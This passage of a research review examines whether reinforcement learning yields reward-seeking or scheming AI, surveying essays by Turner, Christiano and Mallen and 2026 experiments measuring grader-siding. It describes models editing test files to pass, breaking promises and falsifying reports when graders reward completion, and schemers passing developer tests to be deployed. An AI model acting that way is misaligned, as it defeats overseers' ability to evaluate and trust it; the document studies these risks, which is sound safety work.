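r(x) = β log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ] + constant,

where π₀ is the base model, π is the trained model and the constant may differ between prompts. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, training multiplied the odds that an answer checks its work by about 7.4, so the implied reward for checking is 0.5 × log 7.4, or 1.

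This works only if training reached the optimum for that penalty, which it often doesn't. If the observer keeps the same β, further rounds of selection increase the implied reward even though the actual reward hasn't changed. In the Qwen experiments with random rewards, the formula would imply a reward for correct mathematics, though nobody gave one. The formula describes how training changed the model, and some of those changes may be unrelated to what the reward favoured.

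### What the inferred reward describes

If we set v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward becomes α log π(a | s), which is higher for actions the agent already tends to take. This reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, so every soft policy is optimal for some reward, including that of a robot that runs on fixed reflexes. Saying that an agent "optimises r" is therefore trivial unless we restrict r.

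The claim becomes informative when a reward with only a few features predicts what the agent does in environments not used to fit it. The taxi drivers' weights passed such a test, which they could have failed, on routes held back from the fit. This success is still only evidence about behaviour, and it depends on the observer's assumptions about the drivers' beliefs and planning. A driver might weigh distance against traffic, or might habitually follow good routes learned from someone who did.

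The inferred reward is also reliable only for the kinds of states in the recordings. Agents with different motivations can behave alike throughout training, and inverse reinforcement learning would infer the same reward for all of them from recordings of that behaviour. To tell them apart, an observer needs situations where their motivations lead to different actions, or evidence from inside the agents.

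## Does selection by reward produce agents that seek reward?

Recordings of a trained agent usually fit several motivations. But we also know how the agent came to behave as it does, and we can try to work out its motivation from that. A common argument gets from training to reward-seeking in four steps:

1. Training favours behaviour that makes high reward likely.
2. The trained policy resembles the behaviour that training favoured.
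3. On the training tasks, the policy's behaviour therefore goes along with high reward.
4. The agent therefore represents reward and chooses its actions in order to get it.

The first three steps hold approximately. Training can miss a good behaviour that the agent never tried, or reinforce one that merely accompanied success, but after a long training run the agent usually earns much more reward than it did at the start.

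The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. A robot can follow the policy from Levine's model exactly without representing the optimality variable O or the reward. A lookup table, a set of reflexes or a plan for getting litter into the bin could produce the same behavior as a plan for getting a high score.

For the same reason, we can't use the model to rule out reward-seeking. To predict which mechanism training will produce, we need an argument about the mechanisms themselves.

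### Reward as reinforcement

The best-known objection to the fourth step is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents in general, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

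His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the brain would strengthen that thought too, making them slightly more interested in reward for its own sake, but reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward.

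Suppose, similarly, that someone rewards the park robot by pressing a button each time it bins litter, and the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want this, since training has so far strengthened only its computations about litter. A robot that cares about litter also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care less about litter.

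Turner accepts that training selects agents for high reward, but argues that it selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the park, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching bins and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

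*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay by Sam Ringer, makes the same case by imagining training from the model's side. The model wakes up without memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. By the time it wakes again, an algorithm has used the reward to change its parameters slightly, but the model never received the reward. Ringer compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit.

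Ringer applies this to an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the right. This is much less puzzling if training selected for both "go to the coin" and "go right", which earned the same reward, than if the agent wanted the coin during training and then changed its mind.

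Ringer goes too far, however, in concluding that a model can't learn the goal "get more reward" because it doesn't see the reward. People can want things they have never perceived, and a model trained on text about reinforcement learning can infer that something is scoring its work. Designers can also give the model its reward as an input, as one commenter on the essay notes, and return-conditioned policies are an example.

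### Why reward-seekers might win

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Turner's essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Christiano thought limited exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will score highest.

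Suppose a camera scores the robot, and in 5% of tasks the camera misses litter that the robot has put in the bin. A robot that cares only about litter fails those tasks. A reward-seeking robot passes them all, because it makes sure the camera sees the litter. Now suppose we keep only the robots that pass every task. The table shows roughly how many tasks it takes before half of the remaining robots are reward-seekers.

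| Tasks in which the camera errs | Reward-seekers start at 1 in 1,000 | Reward-seekers start at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 270 |
| 1% | 690 | 1,370 |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| None | Never | Never |

Turner's example of the red bin belongs in the last row, where the two kinds of robot earn the same reward and stay in their original ratio. Christiano's argument concerns the other rows. Even a small mismatch will make reward-seekers the majority if selection continues for long enough, and making them initially a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of tasks needed.

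But selection in this example favours showing litter to the camera. A robot with a fixed habit of holding litter up before dropping it would do as well as the reward-seeker, without any idea of reward. The reward-seeker has an advantage only if the scoring errors differ from task to task, so that each would require a separate habit.

Turner asks why we should expect a robot trained in a blue room to think about reward early in training any more than about blue walls. Varied training gives a partial answer, because it breaks the link between success and blue walls, while success still means high reward in every room. Turner allows that a broad range of tasks might strengthen computations about reward, while habits specific to one task are strengthened only in that task.

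*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of how training can select for reward-seeking. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about the grading process, which counts as reward-seeking, or doesn't. It has a separate skill level for each approach, which improves with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts out more effective or if its skill improves faster. When there are many environments, what the agent learns in one can carry over to the others. In the simulations, reward-seeking could take over even from a low starting frequency if there were enough training environments, and the number required followed an approximate power law.

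This prediction assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither assumption is obvious. A commenter points out that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on ordinary skill at each task, training may improve that skill instead. Another notes that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Trait Selection Decomposition, described earlier, is a way to measure these selection pressures instead of assuming them.

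The debate also covers more than one kind of reward-seeking. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Steve Byrnes imagines a health assistant with a reward based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might seize control of its own reward signal, or it might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise without end. Both would be disastrous, but only in the first case does the assistant treat the reward signal as something in the world to be changed. If the assistant can't reach the signal during training, we can't tell from its training rewards which it would do.

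### Behaviour that training never samples

The calculation with the camera started with some reward-seekers already present. Real training can strengthen a pattern only after it has occurred and succeeded, and this is central to Turner's answer to Christiano. His example is a video game glitch that awards a million points after 300 precise actions. A policy that used the glitch would get far more reward than any other, but training will not select that policy if the agent never finds the glitch.

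*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the experiment on switching after failure, measures this limit. In its text game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the model has to give up on the key and switch to a hammer. An average run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to contain a successful switch. When the model's earlier training data included the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it with the normal amount of training. Training also reduced the small probability that the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

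The same experiment also supports Christiano's view. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. The models also learned the general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine kinds of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If reward-seeking is a similar skill, a model could learn it on tasks where it often thinks about the grader and then use it on tasks where it had never done so.

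An agent might also avoid some experiences deliberately. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to like raspberries and can now eat a blueberry that gives a hundred times the reward. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries in future, it may stay away, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent able to predict the effect of its own training could also predict the higher reward, and would eat the blueberry.

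Cannell's reply is convincing for agents that plan using learned estimates of future reward, such as his example, the game-playing system EfficientZero. For other agents, it assumes what is in dispute, because predicting a reward is different from wanting it. Turner later limited the essay's argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't require it to plan using predicted reward.

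Language models are harder to classify. They are often trained with methods of this kind, but they start from a model already trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and reward. Thoughts about the grader may therefore be common from the beginning, as they were for the diner who kept thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) argued that simple experiments could do little to settle the question, because models at the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to deliberately do what training rewards. Researchers have since found trained models reasoning about reward and have begun to measure this reasoning.

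### A causal graph of selection

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could do well in training. Mallen draws a causal graph for an AI that writes code. The AI's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how a second model rates it, and these two results determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the cognitive pattern that produced those actions will have in deployment. That influence has further effects, which might include long-term power.

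To predict whether training will favour a motivation, we find its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would increase the motivation's influence. Suppose an AI wants a high reward number in the log files. If it edits the files without changing the reward used in training, the motivation gains no influence. If its best option is to pass the tests, the motivation gains influence, because passing raises both the logged number and the reward used in training. Whether training selects for a motivation can therefore depend on what the AI is able to do.

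Mallen identifies three families of motivation that could do as well as possible under this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would bring, so they behave well in training to gain that influence. The third family combines narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater, that together produce high reward on the training tasks.

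The families differ when developers openly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. Mallen calls this an honest test.

| Motivation | Position of its target on the graph | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | Close cause of influence | Takes the reward |
| Seeking influence in deployment | Influence itself | Refuses, so that developers will deploy it |
| Scheming | Effect of influence | Refuses, unless misbehaving serves its goal better |
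| Mixture of narrow drives | Earlier causes, or the actions themselves | Depends on which drives the test triggers |

The table omits the motivations that developers intend because those motivations usually don't earn the most reward. If a test contains a mistake, an AI that follows its instructions will sometimes score lower than one that games the test. Developers can narrow this gap by correcting the rewards. They can also change the instructions to permit what training rewards, which researchers call inoculation prompting.

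Mallen uses "motivation" in a weak sense, for a model of how an AI's inputs relate to its outputs, not for a mechanism inside the AI. He notes that we could describe any AI as seeking exactly the actions it takes in each context, which is as trivial as the rewards that fit any policy in inverse reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the two graphs

In Levine's graph, arrows run from the state and action at each step into that step's optimality variable, and no arrow leaves it. In Mallen's graph, being selected gives a cognitive pattern influence over later behaviour, which then affects the world. An agent that understands Mallen's graph could want to be selected because of what selection leads to. Levine's graph excludes this motive because optimality has no effects in it.

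We could add the missing arrows to Levine's graph, from success in training to deployment and from deployment to power. If we condition on success but don't observe its effects, the new arrows don't change the probabilities of the trajectories, because the probabilities of all the possible effects sum to one and drop out. Levine's method therefore selects the same behaviour, though the agent could now have a new reason for it. So the tutorial's mathematics can be correct about the policy and still give no information about scheming.

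The graphs also treat causation differently. Conditioning on success raises the probability of anything associated with success, including traits that merely accompanied it, like the spotted coats of Belyaev's foxes. Mallen's rule leaves out such traits because it counts only what a pattern causes through its behaviour, so it is too narrow as a prediction of what training will produce. But it better explains why an agent might try to be selected, since planning to be selected makes sense only if the agent's actions can affect selection.

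### Priors over motivations

If a reward-seeker and a schemer behave identically throughout training, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so reward gives no evidence about which of the two we have. Ordinary policy gradient can instead increase the lead of whichever was more probable at the start, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* proves.

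Small differences in behaviour can break the tie. Geodesic suggests that selection might favour an honest motive over a scheming one because schemers sometimes defect during training. If a schemer fails one task in a hundred for this reason and an honest model fails none, the schemer's odds fall by a factor of about 2.7 every hundred tasks.

Mallen considers the comparison with Bayesian inference rough, but he recommends treating an AI's motivation as a sample from the posterior instead of assuming that the AI ends up with the motivation that received the largest update. His "prior" covers everything that affects the outcome apart from selection on behaviour. Some of these influences, such as the habits a language model acquires by imitating text, fade as selection continues. Others keep operating throughout training, unlike an ordinary Bayesian prior.

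This prior might favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal that applies everywhere may need fewer parameters than a large collection of habits. It might instead favour mixtures of narrow drives, because habits are quicker to compute. Developers also describe in the training text the motivations they want, which may make those motivations easier to learn.

One commenter on Mallen's essay objected that speed should be treated as part of selection, since slowness can hurt a pattern only by lowering its reward. Mallen replied that a network can do only a limited number of steps before producing each token, regardless of the reward.

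A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that part of this reasoning would gradually disappear if it were never used in training. A schemer needs a rule for when to stop pursuing reward, but the rule has no effect on its score if the occasion to stop never arises in training. An agent that lost the rule might come to seek reward for its own sake. The argument is plausible, but it requires training to erode unused computations, and selection on behaviour alone would leave them unchanged.

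The most disputed consideration is the number of possible goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that a schemer could get high reward with almost any long-term goal, whereas other kinds of model need fairly specific goals. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to find one. Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument. He put more trust in a looser version, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

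Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument about overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are 100 million possible questions about adding two four-digit numbers, and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. Nearly all the functions that answer those 992 correctly give wrong answers to most of the rest. If we counted functions, we would expect the network to fail on new questions, but it learned to add.

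Ordinary training finds functions that generalize well even though networks can also represent ones that don't. Researchers deliberately trained networks that got almost every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones, and these networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds. In the experiment that Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the bad solutions nearby stayed below 53%.

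This refutes the strict argument. The total prior probability of a class matters, not the number of its members. A thousand scheming goals with a prior probability of 0.001% each have a total of 1%, which is less than a single reward-seeking goal at 2%. Dividing the same goals more finely would not change the total. The exponential rule had the same problem with ten paraphrases of one reply.

The evidence about overfitting shows that networks tend to do well on new examples like the ones they trained on. A competent schemer would do well on those too, so this evidence doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Belrose and Pope offer further reasons to expect little scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change gradually with their inputs, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that nobody was watching. These reasons address the prior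 directly because they are claims about which functions networks learn easily.

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a definite goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but that objective works like a Bayesian update on the plans the language model tends to propose. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start plotting to prevent lawsuits.

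Their example shows that an agent can represent a score and select for it without pursuing that score resourcefully in the world. But the example relies on a classifier that has learned simple features of past plans. An agent that reasons about how its grader works could produce plans that no simple classifier would favour.

Belrose and Pope conclude that training only needs to produce good behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. They compare this to a frog that snaps at small black dots. As long as the dots are nearly always flies, it doesn't matter whether the frog is "really" after flies or dots. The distinction would matter if someone filled the pond with black pellets, and similarly, a newly deployed AI may well meet situations that training did not include.

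### Selection by developers

Companies also filter models by testing them before release. If they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. A released model has therefore passed at least two filters, reward and testing, and companies can reject behaviour in testing that was rewarded in training.

Suppose that 100 trained models all score well, and that 60 have the intended motivations, 30 seek reward and 10 are schemers. The developers' tests reject 5% of the models with the intended motivations, 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers. The rate is high for reward-seekers because they reveal their motivation in honest tests.

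| Motivation | Before testing | After testing | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60 | 57 | 83% |
| Reward-seeking | 30 | 3 | 4% |
| Scheming | 10 | 9 | 13% |

The tests cut the share of models with a bad motivation from 40% to 17%, but the share of those bad models that are schemers rises from a quarter to three-quarters. Mallen expects this kind of shift because schemers and influence-seekers want to be deployed, which gives them a reason to pass inspection. They may still fail if they misjudge when someone is testing them.

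Repeated testing can make the tests less reliable. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen warns that if developers train a reward-seeker on something too close to an honest test, it may learn not to believe the test's offer. Developers who keep finding bad motivations have three poor options: release a model they know has a problem, train against the warning signs until they disappear, or fall behind competitors.

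These problems depend on how good the tests are. Developers who could examine a model's internal computations might detect a schemer that behaves perfectly, because a model has less control over its computations than over its answers. Such a test could distinguish motivations that reward can't, though training against its results might eventually make it unreliable too.

### Early accidents and later reflection

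Both Bayes' rule and Mallen's graph leave out the order of events. If the robot tries a crude way of fooling the camera early in training and gets caught, it may never try again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. A commenter on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* similarly warns against picturing training as a choice from all the models that score well, since training reaches a model through many small changes. Mallen accepts that his model will not be very helpful if early events largely determine an AI's motivations.

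Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Mallen's essay left out reflection, which he considered more important than what it covered. People sometimes examine their desires and decide which to keep, and an AI might do the same. Habryka expects this to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want. In a follow-up five months later, Mallen agreed that it might be the dominant cause of AI motivations.

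The follow-up also compares AI with human culture. Much of what people want comes from ideas they learned from one another rather than from the selection that shaped their ancestors. AIs that share a memory could likewise pass ideas between copies after training. The ideas that spread would be those that other copies read and repeat, whether or not they helped earn reward.

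## Experiments on whether training produces reward-seeking

The arguments about motivation depend on quantities that are hard to guess, such as how common reward-seeking is before training and how much it helps. In 2026 several researchers ran experiments on whether training produces reward-seeking. They studied systems ranging from small maze-running networks, whose whole history of rewards is known, to language models trained on a lot of text about graders.

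### Which goal an agent learns in a maze

The CoinRun agent that kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin had learned one of two goals that earned the same reward in training. Brown and Young (2026) studied this kind of ambiguity systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small networks to navigate from images of a maze to an object in it, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 training pipelines, 12 used a single goal and 96 used one goal followed by a second.

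Brown and Young then put each agent in new mazes that contained two objects. Four colours and six shapes, some of which no agent had seen in training, gave 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 attempts for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first.

Since each training maze held only one object, the agents had never had to choose, and they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

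P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( score(B) − score(A) ) ).

This is the exponential rule of Levine's soft policy, with scores in place of Q values. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the rule predicts that the agent will choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects that had never earned them reward.

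Shape usually had more influence than colour, with crosses having the most and black the least. An agent that has learned to find red crosses therefore tends to pursue other crosses rather than other red things, although reward favoured "red" and "cross" equally. The difference comes from how this type of network learns from images, so it is part of the prior rather than an effect of selection.

Training history also affected the agents' preferences. Agents still valued the features of their first goal after a second training stage that didn't reward those features. Selection had little chance to remove these preferences because the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an attraction to the old one didn't reduce reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent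 trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value rings less than if the first goal had been a different colour. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young predicted much of this with a method called latent policy gradients, which describes each agent by a few hidden numbers and simulates how those numbers would change if training pushed them towards more reward plus entropy. The predictions were accurate for a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with a decoy object in the maze, and extended to types of pipeline the method had not been fitted to.

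These agents did what they were selected to do without aiming at reward. They had no input that represented reward and no reason to form a concept of it, so the study is not evidence about what an agent with such a concept would do. One could also read the scores as a summary of what the network attends to rather than as goals.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model has the concept that the maze agents lacked. But as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one will behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing the model's beliefs. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour causally depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

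Telling a model in a prompt what the grader wants is unreliable, because capable models treat the prompt as a possible test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users on the grounds that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, about 4,600 for each belief, in the style of news articles, internal memos, textbooks and other formats. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

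Teaching a model one new belief is not enough to tell whether it seeks reward. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In an early trial, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

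The researchers therefore teach two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = P(comprehension | grader wants it, users don't) − P(comprehension | users want it, grader doesn't).

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, whatever code it prefers, and a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually report the difference in log-odds, so a rise from 1% to 9% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%.

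They first tested the method on models trained to please a known party. Three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still slightly favoured the grader. The original model already did so, and the training had been less effective for this version than for the other two.

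Redwood Research supplied two models for a harder test. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour, in percentage points, for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The synthetic documents didn't mention editing test files, so a habit of editing them could not alone have produced the larger gaps. Both models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying the grader. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

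### The grader's influence over one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Combining the three style choices with the six pairs of parties and two directions for each belief gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

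The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, if at all. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints defer more to any authority they have read about.

This is weaker evidence against the idea that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. A model with no preference between users and the leadership would show no gap between them, however well it remembered what each wanted. Højmark and colleagues separately checked this explanation and others, such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. The rise was clear for short Python problems, but smaller and less certain for realistic programming exercises.

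They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
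|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After learning that the grader wanted the job finished, the late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before any synthetic documents. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. In a second task, where the model could succeed by falsifying a regulatory report, beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint.

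### What else could produce the gap

Unlike most evidence about motives, this experiment distinguishes a model that aims at reward from one that only repeats the behaviour reward selected. The two copies of a checkpoint share the same history of rewards and differ only in the documents they were given later. Habits that ignored the grader would produce the same behaviour in both copies. The late checkpoint's copies behaved differently on these tasks, so its choices depended partly on what it believed the grader would reward. This is the fourth step of the argument from training to reward-seeking.

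Memory is another possible explanation for the dependence. In a published transcript about quotation marks, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. If months of graded programming make facts about graders easier to recall, the gap will grow even in a model with no settled preference for the grader over its developers. In a transcript from the promise task, the model recalled both preferences and followed the grader's, but the researchers chose these examples by hand.

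A model might also treat the grader as an expert. One of the synthetic documents describes comprehensions as a sign of skill that graders recognise, so a model that wants to write good code could follow the grader. This is less plausible for the promise task, where the documents say that what the grader favours conflicts with honesty. Even there, a model might take the grader's view as the best available evidence of what its task is.

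The method also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that many people who saw o3's reasoning from late in this run called the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore found it less worrying. Højmark and colleagues' results don't show whether they were right, because a schemer that seeks approval to gain influence would show the same gap. Distinguishing the two requires something like Mallen's honest tests.

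Evidence from inside a model could help show whether it seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* has no such evidence, as a reader points out in the comments on its forum version. The reader quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers found that suppressing the models' internal representations of being graded reduced some habits that graders encourage and lowered the reward the models earned, so the representations were affecting behaviour. But the habits were mostly matters of style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. They also found that the representations were less active in deployment than in training.

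The trend comes from a single run of one family of models, on mostly short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, which matters because the o3 that people used had been trained further. However, safety training may not remove the tendency, because the released gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before anyone modified it.

### An attempted replication

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same method on Olmo 3, an open language model. Its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The effect did not replicate. Taken at face value, this means a model can go through RLVR without becoming measurably more inclined to side with its grader.

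The amount of training could explain the difference. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one with about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data. The longer-trained version wrote about twice as often that it might be in a test. So reinforcement learning does affect Olmo's reasoning about tests, and the effect may take a long time to build up. The comparison measured how often the model notices a test, which is different from whether it sides with whoever grades it.

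The rewards may also have differed. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work only where the grader makes mistakes, as with the camera that sometimes missed the litter. If the programs that checked Olmo's answers were hard to fool, or Olmo rarely found ways to fool them, selection would have favored reward-seeking only slightly, if at all. Redwood's two models had many ways to fool their graders because they could edit their own tests.

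Olmo's earlier training is another possible explanation. Before RLVR, developers trained it to imitate example answers and to prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's, which may have given it firmer habits of following users. A reader of Højmark and colleagues' forum post similarly suggests that safety training competes with the grader's influence. The leaning of gpt-oss-120b shows that this influence can survive such competition, though it may not always do so.

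Finally, the method may have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the procedure doesn't suit it. Kimi K2.5, for example, had learned to edit test files, yet its gap reached only 15 points, possibly because the documents were about OpenAI, which is less relevant to a model from another company.

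vigji fine-tuned small add-on modules, called adapters, where Højmark and colleagues retrained the o3 checkpoints in full. This difference is unlikely to matter much by itself, since adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b. A more decisive check would be to train a version of Olmo to please its grader and see whether the same documents detect it. If they do, the null result on the ordinary version becomes much more convincing. vigji has released the code, documents, adapters and test outputs, so others can try this.

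### How variety could tip the balance

The variety of training is harder to assess by comparing two models that differ in so many ways. *Physics of RL*, the toy model introduced earlier, gives a precise account of how it might matter. In one environment, the average reward is

R = p s + (1 − p) l,

where p is the probability that an attempt includes reasoning about the grader, s is the average reward of attempts that do, and l is the average reward of those that don't. The model calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1, so it writes each as a sigmoid of an unrestricted number: p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and l = σ(y), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

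Training moves z, x and y in the direction that increases R. With equal learning rates, differentiating R gives

dz/dt = p (1 − p) (s − l),

dx/dt = p s (1 − s),

dy/dt = (1 − p) l (1 − l).

In the first equation, reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If reward-seeking starts out rare, almost every attempt trains the local skill. Reward-seeking then has to become common before the local skill catches up, and in a single environment it usually doesn't.

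Now suppose there are N identical environments. The habit of thinking about the grader transfers fully between them, but skills don't transfer at all. Every environment then pushes the same z, so the first equation gains a factor of N and the others stay as they were. While p is small, this gives

dp/dt ≈ N p² (s − l),

and therefore

1/p(t) ≈ 1/p₀ − N × (total of s − l up to time t),

where p₀ is the starting probability. Reward-seeking takes off if the right-hand side gets close to zero before the local skill catches up.

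Let s start at 0.8 and l at 0.2. While reward-seeking is rare, s barely changes and l follows the third equation. By the time l reaches 0.8, the total of s − l is about 3.9. Reward-seeking therefore takes over if N exceeds about 1 / (3.9 p₀).

| Attempts that reason about the grader at first | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,600 |

If the habit is ten times rarer, ten times as many environments are needed, so the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic axes.

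This is the power law from the post's simulations, where the line stayed nearly straight even when transfer between environments weakened as they became less similar. The simulations covered up to 10,000 environments in three arrangements. The post rescaled the arrangements to make them comparable, so the slopes are informative but the absolute numbers of environments are not.

The conclusion depends heavily on what transfers. If local skills transferred as fully as the habit of thinking about the grader, N would multiply the third equation as well. In the worked case, variety would then speed up training without changing which strategy won.

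*Physics of RL* makes other crude assumptions. It adds up transfers between environments as if they never interfered. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help the model when it does think about the grader. The post calls this unrealistic and notes that relaxing it in one direction would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

Variety can't replace the amount of training either. In the worked case, adding environments also adds training, because each one gets its full share. If developers instead divided a fixed amount of training among more environments, local skills would improve more slowly, but the habit would spread no faster than before. A habit that starts out ten times rarer would still need about ten times as much training in total.

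On this account, the o3 and Olmo runs could fall on opposite sides of the boundary. But o3 might equally have started with more reasoning about graders, and the theoretical model can fit either explanation after the fact. It assumes that some attempts are already reward-seeking, so it gives conditions under which reward-seeking spreads but no evidence that any real language model seeks reward. The post proposes a test with small language models, in which researchers would set the advantage of reward-seeking themselves, train on one environment and then on several, and measure what transfers.

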